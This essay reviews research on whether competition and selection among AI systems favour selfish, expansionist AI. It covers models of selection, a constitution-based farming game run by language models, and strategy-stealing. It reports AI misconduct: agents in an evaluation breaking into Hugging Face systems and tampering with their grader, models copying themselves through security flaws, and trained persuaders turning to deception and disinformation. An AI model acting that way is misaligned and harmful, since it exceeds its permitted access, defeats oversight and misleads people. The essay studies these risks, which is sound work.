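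His historical evidence is that AI has become less transparent as it has improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but their developers understood them less well. This suggests that competition can favour performance at the expense of safety. But it is weak evidence that competition favours expansion, because a chess program can be hard to understand and still do nothing except play chess.

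The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that he couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so convincing. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, yet he offered a chain of verbal arguments where biologists and economists would normally build a model. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, and that most people don't want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. He also wanted it to include people's ability to write contracts that reward an AI for good work and to stop investing in one that shirks.

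Boudry and Friederich develop a similar point by comparing today's AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of the selfishness that Hendrycks expects. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild.

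They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to argue that AI will evolve, then predicts selfishness from cases such as lions and cuckoos, where no intelligent breeder selects. Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He argued that AI developers make most of their choices to stay competitive, so the distinction between natural and artificial selection doesn't tell us much. A developer who breeds a more restrained AI may lose customers to one who doesn't.

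The accusation is fair where Hendrycks reasons from wild animals to AI. It doesn't answer his claim that developers may be able to choose any AI they like but will go out of business if they choose the wrong one. Which AI is the wrong one depends on what customers and regulators reward. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents were expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its engineers don't understand it as well.

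A domesticated species or AI can also expand a great deal. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of mammals. Cattle spread because people found them useful and cleared land for them, not because they were selfish or sought territory. A docile warehouse AI could spread to every town in the same way. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons. An owner who wants a hundred warehouses would likewise select for an AI that acquires them.

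### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI, AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that copy themselves best become common.

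Ecosystem selection has a clearer connection to expansion. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the argument, self-replicating AI would use some of the same resources as people, so an efficient replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. The replicator wouldn't have to be very intelligent, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

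Some evidence about how ecosystem selection affects software comes from Tierra, an artificial world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra and systems like it produced selfish replicators, parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races. Nobody had rewarded the programs for taking resources from each other. However, researchers kept them confined, and they were far simpler than a modern AI agent.

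Müller and colleagues also doubt that developers will keep control of the AI systems they breed. Farmers can breed cows for milk without making them harder to control, but breeding AI systems for intelligence could help those systems deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry's more general point is better: greater intelligence doesn't by itself give a system a wish to escape. But Müller and colleagues are mainly concerned with the ability to escape, and a system could acquire the wish in some other way.

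The two sides disagree about how close present methods come to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have successors. Müller and colleagues also point to openly available models, which thousands of users can copy and modify. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He expects their choices to produce variety, because different breeders want different things.

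Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to the journal that had published the warning. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeders can test only how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A calculation supports them. Suppose a warehouse AI does something disastrous once in every 100,000 jobs. A trial of 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, yet the AI will cause about ten disasters in its first million jobs. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but they could not sell a million identical copies of one dog, as a developer could with an AI.

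Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves in the wild would be dangerous and hard to remove, because any imperfect attempt to remove them selects for copies that can evade it. Suppose there are a million stray copies of an AI, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up program destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. If the survivors multiply back to a million before each new sweep, hidden copies make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. If a gentler program destroyed half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the hidden ones, hidden copies would take 23 sweeps to become the majority. The stricter program is still the better choice if it acts early enough. If no copy can hide yet and none has time to multiply, three sweeps would leave about one copy in a million.

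Boudry doubts that such an outbreak would end the world, because computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring for software that can spread widely. In the T4 experiments described earlier, rapacious viruses took over when they could spread anywhere, and a program on the internet isn't limited to nearby computers.

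The two scenarios can also be hard to tell apart. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests that regulators check five things: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether those copies keep its memories or code, whether anything changes between copies, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as rented computers. A warehouse AI could meet all five criteria while its owner still believed she was breeding it. For example, she might let it rent servers, rewrite its own instructions and keep whichever version earned most, and then not check on it for a year.

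### What "selfish" means, and whether selfish AIs expand

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish intention. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which lets them have more cubs of their own sooner, and they don't need to know why this works. An AI that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed is also selfish by this definition, even if it doesn't know what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

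When selfishness is defined this broadly, the claim that selection favours it is partly true by definition, because a trait that spreads has usually helped its own information to spread. Boudry and Friederich observe that one could also describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly using floppy ears to manipulate people. That isn't exactly wrong, but it adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. The substantive question is whether selection will produce AIs that take resources people would not have chosen to give them.

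Hendrycks expects this mainly because power is useful. An AI with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, so more people will adopt it. It can also make itself hard to switch off, for example by becoming essential to daily operations. A warehouse AI that has tied itself into payroll, security and trucking contracts will probably outlast one that is easy to remove.

He also argues that the mechanisms that restrain selfishness in nature would mostly work between AIs and leave humans out. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs are not related to people. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but a group of only AIs might beat one that included people. The argument is strongest for AI systems that no longer depend on people, and today's systems still do.

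In his appendix, Hendrycks accepts that selfishness doesn't always lead to seeking power. An agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that gives some of them to its offspring, and elephants have evolved to be much smaller and less powerful in places without predators. He also doubts that an AI obsessed with paperclips would survive long among AIs without that obsession. His argument therefore supports expansion by a lineage, meaning a family of related AIs, more than expansion by any individual AI. A lineage could occupy millions of computers even if each AI in it used very little and wanted no more.

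Other critics argue that AI systems lack the drives that would make them selfish. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes how evolution gave animals internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out, so eating them is selected against without the animal having to be poisoned. The paper contrasts this with language models, which take their goals from users' requests. Boudry similarly distinguishes an animal's permanent drives from a program's narrow, temporary goals. He thinks drives for survival and dominance would have to come from direct programming or a very long period of blind selection.

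The OpenAI evaluation mentioned earlier is a problem for this view. *Alignment by Socialization* recounts that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They had not been through millions of generations of competition in the wild, so AI agents can evidently seek resources outside their assigned environment without an evolved instinct to do so. But this is evidence about how agents behave under pressure to score well, and it doesn't show that agents which behave this way will leave more successors, especially if their developers notice.

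### Formal models of selection among AIs

Economists have since built models of the kind Cowen asked for. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes considered an economy in which firms use AI to help produce more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines could then displace machines that produce efficiently.

Suppose, for example, that an AI runs a factory that makes both goods for sale and new AIs like itself. An efficient AI makes 10 new AIs in each cycle. A distorting one makes 12, which uses materials that would have been worth more as goods. If buyers can't tell the two types apart, the distorting type grows from 1% of the population to a majority in 26 cycles. If owners notice the missing profit and scrap more than one in six of the distorting type's new AIs, its share shrinks instead. The outcome depends on how well owners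 can trace low profits to the AI responsible.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, each AI either reinvests everything it earns in making more AIs or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people. AIs with the same software form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, all the AIs in a lineage fail together with probability p and then need someone to restore them.

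People would prefer to restore the AIs that helped, but they make mistakes. They restore a helpful AI with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. AIs may also be able to restore themselves to some extent. Let a be their capacity to do this, divided by the human capacity to restore them. If people offer only restoration, and s is above one half, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

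p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one.

Helping people insures a lineage of AIs against failures, because people restore the AIs that helped them. Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles, helping costs 10% of earnings, people never make mistakes, and AIs can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps will disappear at the first failure. Under the formula, the best share of helpful AIs in a lineage is 20%, which reduces its growth in a normal cycle by 2%. The incentive to help is weaker if people restore some unhelpful AIs by mistake, or if AIs can repair themselves and so need people less.

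Lo and Zhao derive a threshold for each. Selection favours some helpfulness only if people are accurate enough,

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + a) + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p],

and only if AIs remain dependent enough,

a < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

The table applies both to the same example.

| Accuracy of human support | Best share of helpful behaviour if AIs can't restore themselves | Self-repair at which helpfulness disappears, relative to human capacity |
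|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | Already gone |

With these numbers, selection favours helpfulness only if people identify the right AIs more than about 85.5% of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, selection stops favouring helpfulness once AIs can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can.

Direct payment is more effective than insurance. Suppose people also reward AIs in normal times, with the same accuracy, and each reward is a fraction B of the AI's usual earnings. Selection then favours lineages that always help if (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90% accuracy, a service that costs 10% of earnings needs a reward of 12.5% of earnings. This partly supports Cowen, because customers who pay for good service can make it spread. But the payment has to go to the AI that provided the service. If an AI makes everyone richer and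 all AIs benefit equally, selection favours the ones that contributed nothing.

Expansion can undermine these incentives. If people can restore only a fixed number of AIs, a larger AI population means less help for each of them. Suppose AIs start with 2% of the human capacity for restoration and people make no mistakes. Once the AI population is a little over ten times larger, helpfulness is no longer advantageous, even though no AI has become better at repairing itself. Lo and Zhao show that the loss of helpfulness becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. If it can't, failures keep shrinking the population, and helpfulness may return.

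People may also stop checking which AIs deserve support, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still enjoy much of the benefit. In the model, people who check can do as well as those who don't only if they get some extra benefit for themselves and enough others also check. Stricter control isn't a simple solution, because when people judge AIs imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour AIs that merely look helpful or find ways around the rules.

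The thresholds are exact results about a simplified world, and nobody has measured p, c, s or a for real AI systems. Lo and Zhao also assume that AIs which reinvest everything harm people and that helpful ones benefit them. Helpful AIs can still expand, however. If an AI's normal earnings pay for 1.5 successors, an AI that gives up 10% of them still pays for 1.35, so a population of entirely helpful AIs would grow by 35% per cycle in normal times. The model identifies conditions under which selection favours AIs that share some of the proceeds of growth, not AIs that refrain from growing.

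### What does the selecting now

Training, developers and customers all select among AI systems or their behaviours today, and they don't necessarily favour the same ones.

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This selects among patterns of computation inside one model, whereas Hendrycks mostly discusses selection among whole systems. One way to predict an AI's motives, called the behavioural selection model, is to ask which motives would lead to behaviour that training then strengthens.

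AIs with very different motives can do equally well in training. Suppose training rewards a warehouse AI for punctual deliveries. One version wants high scores. Another wants to control as many warehouses as possible in the long run, and delivers on time because that will get it deployed. A third has picked up useful habits, such as loading the oldest parcels first. All three could earn the same score, but only the second has a standing reason to expand after deployment. Training could therefore produce an expansionist AI without rewarding expansion, but developers couldn't tell from the scores whether it had, or whether this motive was more likely than the others.

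*Alignment by Socialization* illustrates how much the environment affects which behaviour selection favours. In its model, the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Every copy of an AI in a generation faces the same conditions, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A single copy does best by always pursuing the task, but a lineage in which every copy did so would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. If developers train the same AI in an environment that rewards only the task, selection favours ignoring the rule.

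Developers then decide which trained models to release. Boudry argues that they select against bad behaviour, since companies retrain models that deceive people and newer models have scored better on alignment tests. This does select for restraint, but only in behaviour that developers can detect. Hendrycks points out that training rewards answers people believe are true, which may favour an AI that tells them what they want to hear.

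Customers have the same weakness, as Batu El and James Zou showed in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between competing messages, and training made the small models more likely to write the kind that won. The table shows the main results.

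| Setting | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These are relative increases, so disinformation in the social media posts nearly tripled, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, and real customers may discover that a seller has lied and stop buying. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the assumption that an AI that pleases people must also serve them. Cowen's argument and the comparison with domestic animals both depend on that assumption.

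### Evidence for expansion

El and Zou's models became more deceptive, but they didn't acquire anything. They had no money to spend and no way to copy themselves, and a successful sales pitch earned them no extra computing power. Like the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, the experiment supports the general claim that selection can change AI systems in ways nobody asked for, but didn't test whether selection makes them expand.

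Evidence is also accumulating that AI systems can expand. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they copied themselves to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They say this behaviour is "not yet a consequence of evolution". An ability to spread makes ecosystem selection possible, but someone would still have to show that systems that spread leave descendants that spread more.

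A direct test would let AI agents spend their earnings on computing power, new sites or copies of themselves, and let customers choose which agents to keep. Growth would improve the service in some groups of agents but not in others. If later generations acquired more only in the groups where growth improved the service, customers would be selecting for usefulness, with expansion as a side effect. If later generations also acquired more in the other groups, and more than in a control group where agents were replaced at random, that would be much stronger evidence for Hendrycks's conclusion.

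## Whether AI with limited goals can persist among expanding rivals

Suppose a developer manages to build a warehouse AI whose only goal is to run one building well, while the systems around it keep acquiring sites. Twenty years later, the limit on this AI could have failed in three ways.

The AI may still want only its one building but own forty more that it bought to protect the first. Its goal may have changed because its developer retrained it or it rewrote its own instructions. Or it may have kept its goal and stayed small until a rival took the building.

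These failures differ in how easily anyone can undo them. An AI that bought forty buildings for protection has no reason to keep them once the danger has passed, but one whose goal has been rewritten will still have a reason to keep them. A displaced AI can return only if someone saved a copy and has somewhere to run it. Preventing one failure can cause another. If the AI refuses to buy extra buildings, it is easier to displace, and a developer who sees it losing to rivals has a reason to remove the limit on its goal.

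### Limits that users pay to remove

Some researchers once hoped to make AI safe by building a "tool AI", which would only answer questions and have no power to act, unlike an "agent AI". Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driver to choose one. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not keep AI limited in this way for long.

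Speed is one reason for an AI's owner to remove human approval, and it matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a warehouse AI takes nine minutes to plan a delivery round and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Removing the manager saves a tenth of the time. If a better AI plans the round in one second, removing the manager makes the process 61 times faster. In Gwern's example from chess, people also became less useful. When teams of humans and programs played each other, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

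Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and how long to think about it. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps.

That comparison covers only performance on the task. People limit an AI to prevent rare disasters, which don't affect its measured performance until they happen. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of such disasters could slow the change, but developers have still moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same commercial explanation, that laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want it.

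But an AI can act without trying to expand. A warehouse AI can book trucks all day with the goal of running only one building. Users of tool AI gave up the limit on acting because it slowed them down. They would have the same reason to give up a limit on growth only if growth benefited them. A plumber who wants to keep the business small would gain nothing by paying for a more expansionist AI.

An AI could also propose the change itself. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan for its controller, using whatever resources the controller has. One of those resources is the AI, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anything else available. A warehouse AI asked how to reduce late deliveries might therefore recommend that its owner let it buy trucks. It could recommend this without wanting power, but the owner would still have to agree.

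### Restraint in a farming game

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang studies whether restrained agents could protect one another from being rewritten and displaced. The paper describes an economy of farms run by AI agents, where half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every barley farmer meets a hops farmer at random, and if both agree to trade, both can make beer. Each then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in each round, and the surviving farms gain the replacements in proportion to what they invested. Humans write the agents' original principles, which Chassang calls a constitution, but have no other control.

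A farm that gives away half its beer invests half as much as a selfish farm with the same harvest, so it wins half as many new farms. If sharing farms trade with everyone, they disappear for the same reason type B did in the leasing example.

Farms that share can try to protect themselves by refusing to trade with farms that don't. The game makes this possible because each farmer sees its partner's constitution before deciding. But a farm that keeps sharing can drop this refusal and lose nothing, because the others still trade with farms that share. Selection therefore doesn't remove such farms, and they may become common by chance. Once most farms accept selfish partners, a farm can stop sharing without losing much trade.

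The farms could add a rule against trading with anyone who accepts selfish partners. That would enforce the refusal to trade with selfish farms, but no farm would check whether others followed the new rule, so farms could drop it without penalty. However many rules they add, the last one is unenforced, and Chassang proves that no finite list of such rules is stable. A population of entirely selfish farms is stable, because a newcomer that shares grows more slowly and a newcomer that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

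The gap closes if the constitution also requires each farm to refuse to trade with any farm that lacks one of the constitution's rules, including this one. A farm that drops any rule then loses all its trade with the majority.

Suppose a fraction u of the farms are selfish and the rest follow the self-referring rule and give away a fraction s of their beer. If a successful trade yields one unit of beer, a selfish farm invests u on average, since only other selfish farms will trade with it. An enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u). The enforcers grow faster as long as

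u < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If they give away half their beer, the threshold is one third of the population. Selfish farms will die out below that share and take over above it. Enforcers trying to return would have to exceed two thirds.

### Why repeated mutation favours the selfish farms

Because of this difference, the enforcers' stability doesn't last if constitutions keep changing. Chassang considers a population of N farms in which one farm is replaced at a time and mutations are rare. A single selfish farm among enforcers eventually takes over with probability

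1/(2 − s)^(N−1),

while a single enforcer among selfish farms takes over with probability

[(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

Dividing the second expression by the first gives (1 − s)^(N−1), and the enforcers' long-run share of the population can't exceed this ratio. If there are ten farms and enforcers give half their beer to humans, a selfish mutant takes over about one time in 38 and an enforcer about one time in 19,683, so the enforcers' long-run share is about 0.2%. If they gave away a tenth of their beer instead, their share would be about 28% with ten farms but 0.003% with a hundred.

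The calculation assumes that enforcers turn selfish as often as selfish farms turn into enforcers. Chassang considers this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it exactly.

But we can't tell from the formula how soon the enforcers will lose. In a population of a hundred that gives away half its beer, a single selfish mutant takes over about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. If mutations were rare and isolated, the enforcers could last longer than anyone would need them to. They are in much more danger when many constitutions change at once, since this can push the selfish farms past one third without a long run of luck. AI agents that revise their own instructions every day are closer to that situation.

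Chassang therefore proposes a "pragmatic" enforcer that shares its beer and refuses to trade with other types only when its own type is common. While pragmatists are in the minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. Once they are at least half the population, they can refuse outsiders. They start sharing at a higher threshold, two thirds of the population if they eventually give away half their beer. They never grow more slowly than selfish farms. With only these two types and very rare mutations, every farm is pragmatic at least half the time.

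Whenever the pragmatists are in the minority, they protect the principle by suspending it and give humans nothing, though that may be when humans need the beer most. A warehouse AI built this way would stay small if its neighbours were restrained, but would expand as hard as any of them if they were greedy.

### What language models did in the game

Chassang then had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make the farms' decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. In every round the simulation replaced 40 farms, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won it.

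Each farm's only memory was a constitution with room for ten short principles, so rules about humans took up space that could have held notes on which seeds grew best. After each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten slots from scratch, using only that round's results. The model then revised every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to keep existing information and add what it had learned.

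The altruists began with a rule to return at least half their beer to humans. Simple enforcers also refused partners that didn't promise at least 40%, and norm enforcers added the self-referring rule. The pragmatists returned half if their partner had promised to share and 30% otherwise. They also relaxed their trading rules if farms had returned less than 40% on average in the previous round.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
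|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Simple enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The norm enforcers gave away a larger share than the simple enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. The pragmatists refused about as many trades but still gave humans 25% more beer than the norm enforcers, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The pragmatists also came first in simulations with two other models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini, although the gpt-5-mini results came from single runs.

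Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, the altruists and both kinds of unconditional enforcer were giving away only about 6%. The pragmatists shared more than the other enforcers throughout, but their sharing declined too. Few constitutions became purely selfish. More often, the promise to humans became weaker or conditional, or was replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, even though much of the sharing this enforcement was supposed to protect had stopped.

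Random rewriting alone could have caused much of the altruists' decline, so displacement may explain less of it than it seems to. Each round, any particular slot had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten. Half of all lines of descent would therefore lose their original sharing rule within 28 rounds, even if every farm grew equally fast. If farms gave away half their beer until they lost the rule and nothing afterwards, they would give away an average of about 18% over 100 rounds, not far above the altruists' 13.9%. This is a rough estimate, because a rewritten principle could mention humans again and the later revisions could weaken a rule without deleting it.

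A control that replaced farms at random, like the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, would help separate the two causes. The differences between constitutions are better evidence that the trading rules mattered, because every group faced the same rate of random rewriting.

Enforcement also requires farms that need each other, and Chassang accepts that it can't work if production becomes concentrated and integrated. An agent that grows both barley and hops isn't hurt when others refuse to trade with it. The agents also need to know each other's principles, and a published constitution doesn't prove that an agent follows it.

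Agents can lose a limit through contact with others even if nobody copies or retrains them. Chassang quotes the reasoning of agents in the Hugging Face break-in. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). Chassang compares the spread of such reasoning to memes, ideas that pass from one mind to another. The example doesn't persuade every agent, though, since another saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused.

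### Why giving things away is only a stand-in for a bounded goal

An altruistic farm gives half its beer to humans and invests the other half no matter how many farms it already has, so its growth has no set limit. The game therefore tests whether a commitment to give away resources can survive competition, which is a related but different question from whether a bounded goal can survive.

An agent that wanted to keep exactly one farm would have a harder time in this economy, where each farm has a 40% chance of dying in every round. To win as many farms as it expects to lose, the agent has to invest as much beer as the average farm, so if the average is nine units, it must also invest nine. If it invested nothing, it would have a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds.

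This pressure comes from the turnover as well as the rivals. Chassang chose a high death rate so that the simulations would need less computation. A warehouse AI whose owner has a fifty-year lease could hold its one building while investing very little, even if everyone around it were expanding.

### Competing now and spending later

According to one argument, agents with unusual values don't have to lose ground. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where humans control 99% of resources and an AI with alien values controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and each could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can copy the AI in this way and gain flexible influence,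 meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes borrow an opponent's winning strategy.

Suppose two warehouse AIs each start with 100 units and earn 10% a year. One wants to move parcels and the other wants to plant trees. If the tree planter spends half its earnings on trees every year and the parcel mover reinvests everything, after 50 years the tree planter will have about 1,150 units and the parcel mover about 11,700. But the tree planter could also reinvest everything for 50 years and then start planting. It would keep pace with its rival until then and could plant far more trees in the end.

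Patience protects the tree planter's values here, but it doesn't limit the tree planter's expansion. For 50 years, an observer would see two AIs expanding at the same rate. If every agent with good values followed this advice, competition would not remove their values, but they would all expand.

The advice also assumes that the agent will want the resources later. Suppose the tree planter wanted ten hectares of woodland and already has them. It then has nothing left to buy in year 50. It might still expand for safety, so what it should do depends on the kind of limit its goal has.

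| What the goal limits | Does copying an expanding rival help? | Most likely way for the limit to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes, if extra resources make the amount safer and cost little | The agent expands to protect what it has |
| Period | Only until the deadline | A rival displaces the agent after the deadline, when it no longer cares |
| Region | Yes, if outside resources help to defend the region | The agent expands beyond the region |
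| Effort or side effects | No, because expansion is itself a cost | A rival displaces the agent, or a developer removes the limit |

An agent with a limited amount to protect can copy its rivals most easily if it has no other use for its surplus. It then gives up nothing by reinvesting the surplus, just as the lone agent considered earlier gave up nothing by adding spare units when they were free. An agent that dislikes expansion can't copy its rivals without giving up part of what it wants. So strategy-stealing is least helpful to AIs with the designs that best restrain them when they are alone.

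Christiano discusses a milder version of this problem. If the alien AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future while humans use only a tenth of theirs that way, its 1% share could become roughly 10%. He calls this a one-time advantage and suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. A satisfied agent may have almost no such preferences, so on this count it has hardly any influence to lose. That is reasonable if the question is who will shape the future, but the agent could still lose its ten hectares if whoever shapes the future wants them.

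Some strategies are also impossible to copy. An agent with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't usefully make the same threat. A satisfied agent can often keep the peace by handing over everything it doesn't need, since this doesn't hurt its goal. It gets into trouble when rivals demand resources it does need, and by then it may have given away the means to defend them.

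Wei Dai objected in a comment on the essay that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will lose to an AI that plans freely for the long term. Christiano replied that he had in mind preferences such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Such a preference makes the AI more competitive, but only by giving it an expansionist task. An AI asked to run one warehouse would not become more competitive in this way.

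Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a good enough approximation to reveal where the problems are. He also points out that a majority needn't copy a dangerous minority if it can stop that minority. Stopping an aggressor may suit agents with limited goals better than copying it, since it doesn't require them to keep growing afterwards.

### Rivals that want the race itself

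Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding races that harm everyone, such as arms races and Hanson's race to colonize space, because every participant would prefer a way out and better technology may make commitments easier to enforce.

Locust-like agents, which want to consume resources quickly, can outrun agents with other goals. Suppose an agent reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wants paperclips would refuse, because it wants to make the galaxy's matter into paperclips. It might also agree with other agents that none of them will burn galaxies. A locust-like agent would have no interest in that agreement. It would burn the galaxy and, if both started together, arrive first everywhere. Agents with other goals can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources they were competing for.

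An agent with a bounded goal might survive next to a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer would gain very little from the last ten hectares of woodland that the agent owns, so it could leave them alone if taking them meant a fight that used up a lot of resources. A locust-like agent that cares only about total growth can make the same calculation. But Carlsmith imagines locusts that also love building weapons. The prospect of a fight wouldn't deter them, and the woodland's owner would have nothing to offer them.

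Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose the rival that would be hardest to beat, and the process that produces real competitors may never produce that one. When an audience member objected that nobody is a complete locust today, he answered that there could still be a gradient, with each small increase in the desire for growth bringing a small advantage. Whether it does depends on the environment. In the pricing example, competition rewarded a distaste for size, so a stronger desire for growth can also be a disadvantage.

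How much damage locusts could do depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack. One reader of *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thinks it is about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, so that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Resources in space are far away and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first might hold them with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. But the reader also notes that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge an attack. The reader also sees around a 40% chance that some agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical chain reaction that would destroy everything it reached. These figures are one person's judgments, but an agent with a bounded goal would also depend on the balance between attack and defence, as Jervis's satisfied states did.

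Another audience member suggested that competition can reward goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A limited AI could therefore survive as long as someone with money wanted one. The owner of a single warehouse may be happy to pay for a limited AI, but the AI then depends on the owner keeping a warehouse.

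Limited agents could also join forces against an expanding one, as Millidge expects agents of roughly equal power to do. Millidge thinks envy helps humans form such coalitions, because it turns people against anyone who is becoming much more powerful than the rest. An AI that is content with one building has no such envy. It may not object as a neighbour grows from two buildings to two thousand, and may want to join a coalition only when the neighbour is stronger than all the others combined. Its designers could make it respond to threats earlier, but then it would be competing for safety long before anyone had attacked it.

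### Keeping successors faithful

An AI that lasts for decades will probably hand over to newer versions of itself, and its goals may gradually change from one version to the next. Carlsmith lists caring less about this value drift as one possible competitive advantage. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can avoid spending resources on checking them.

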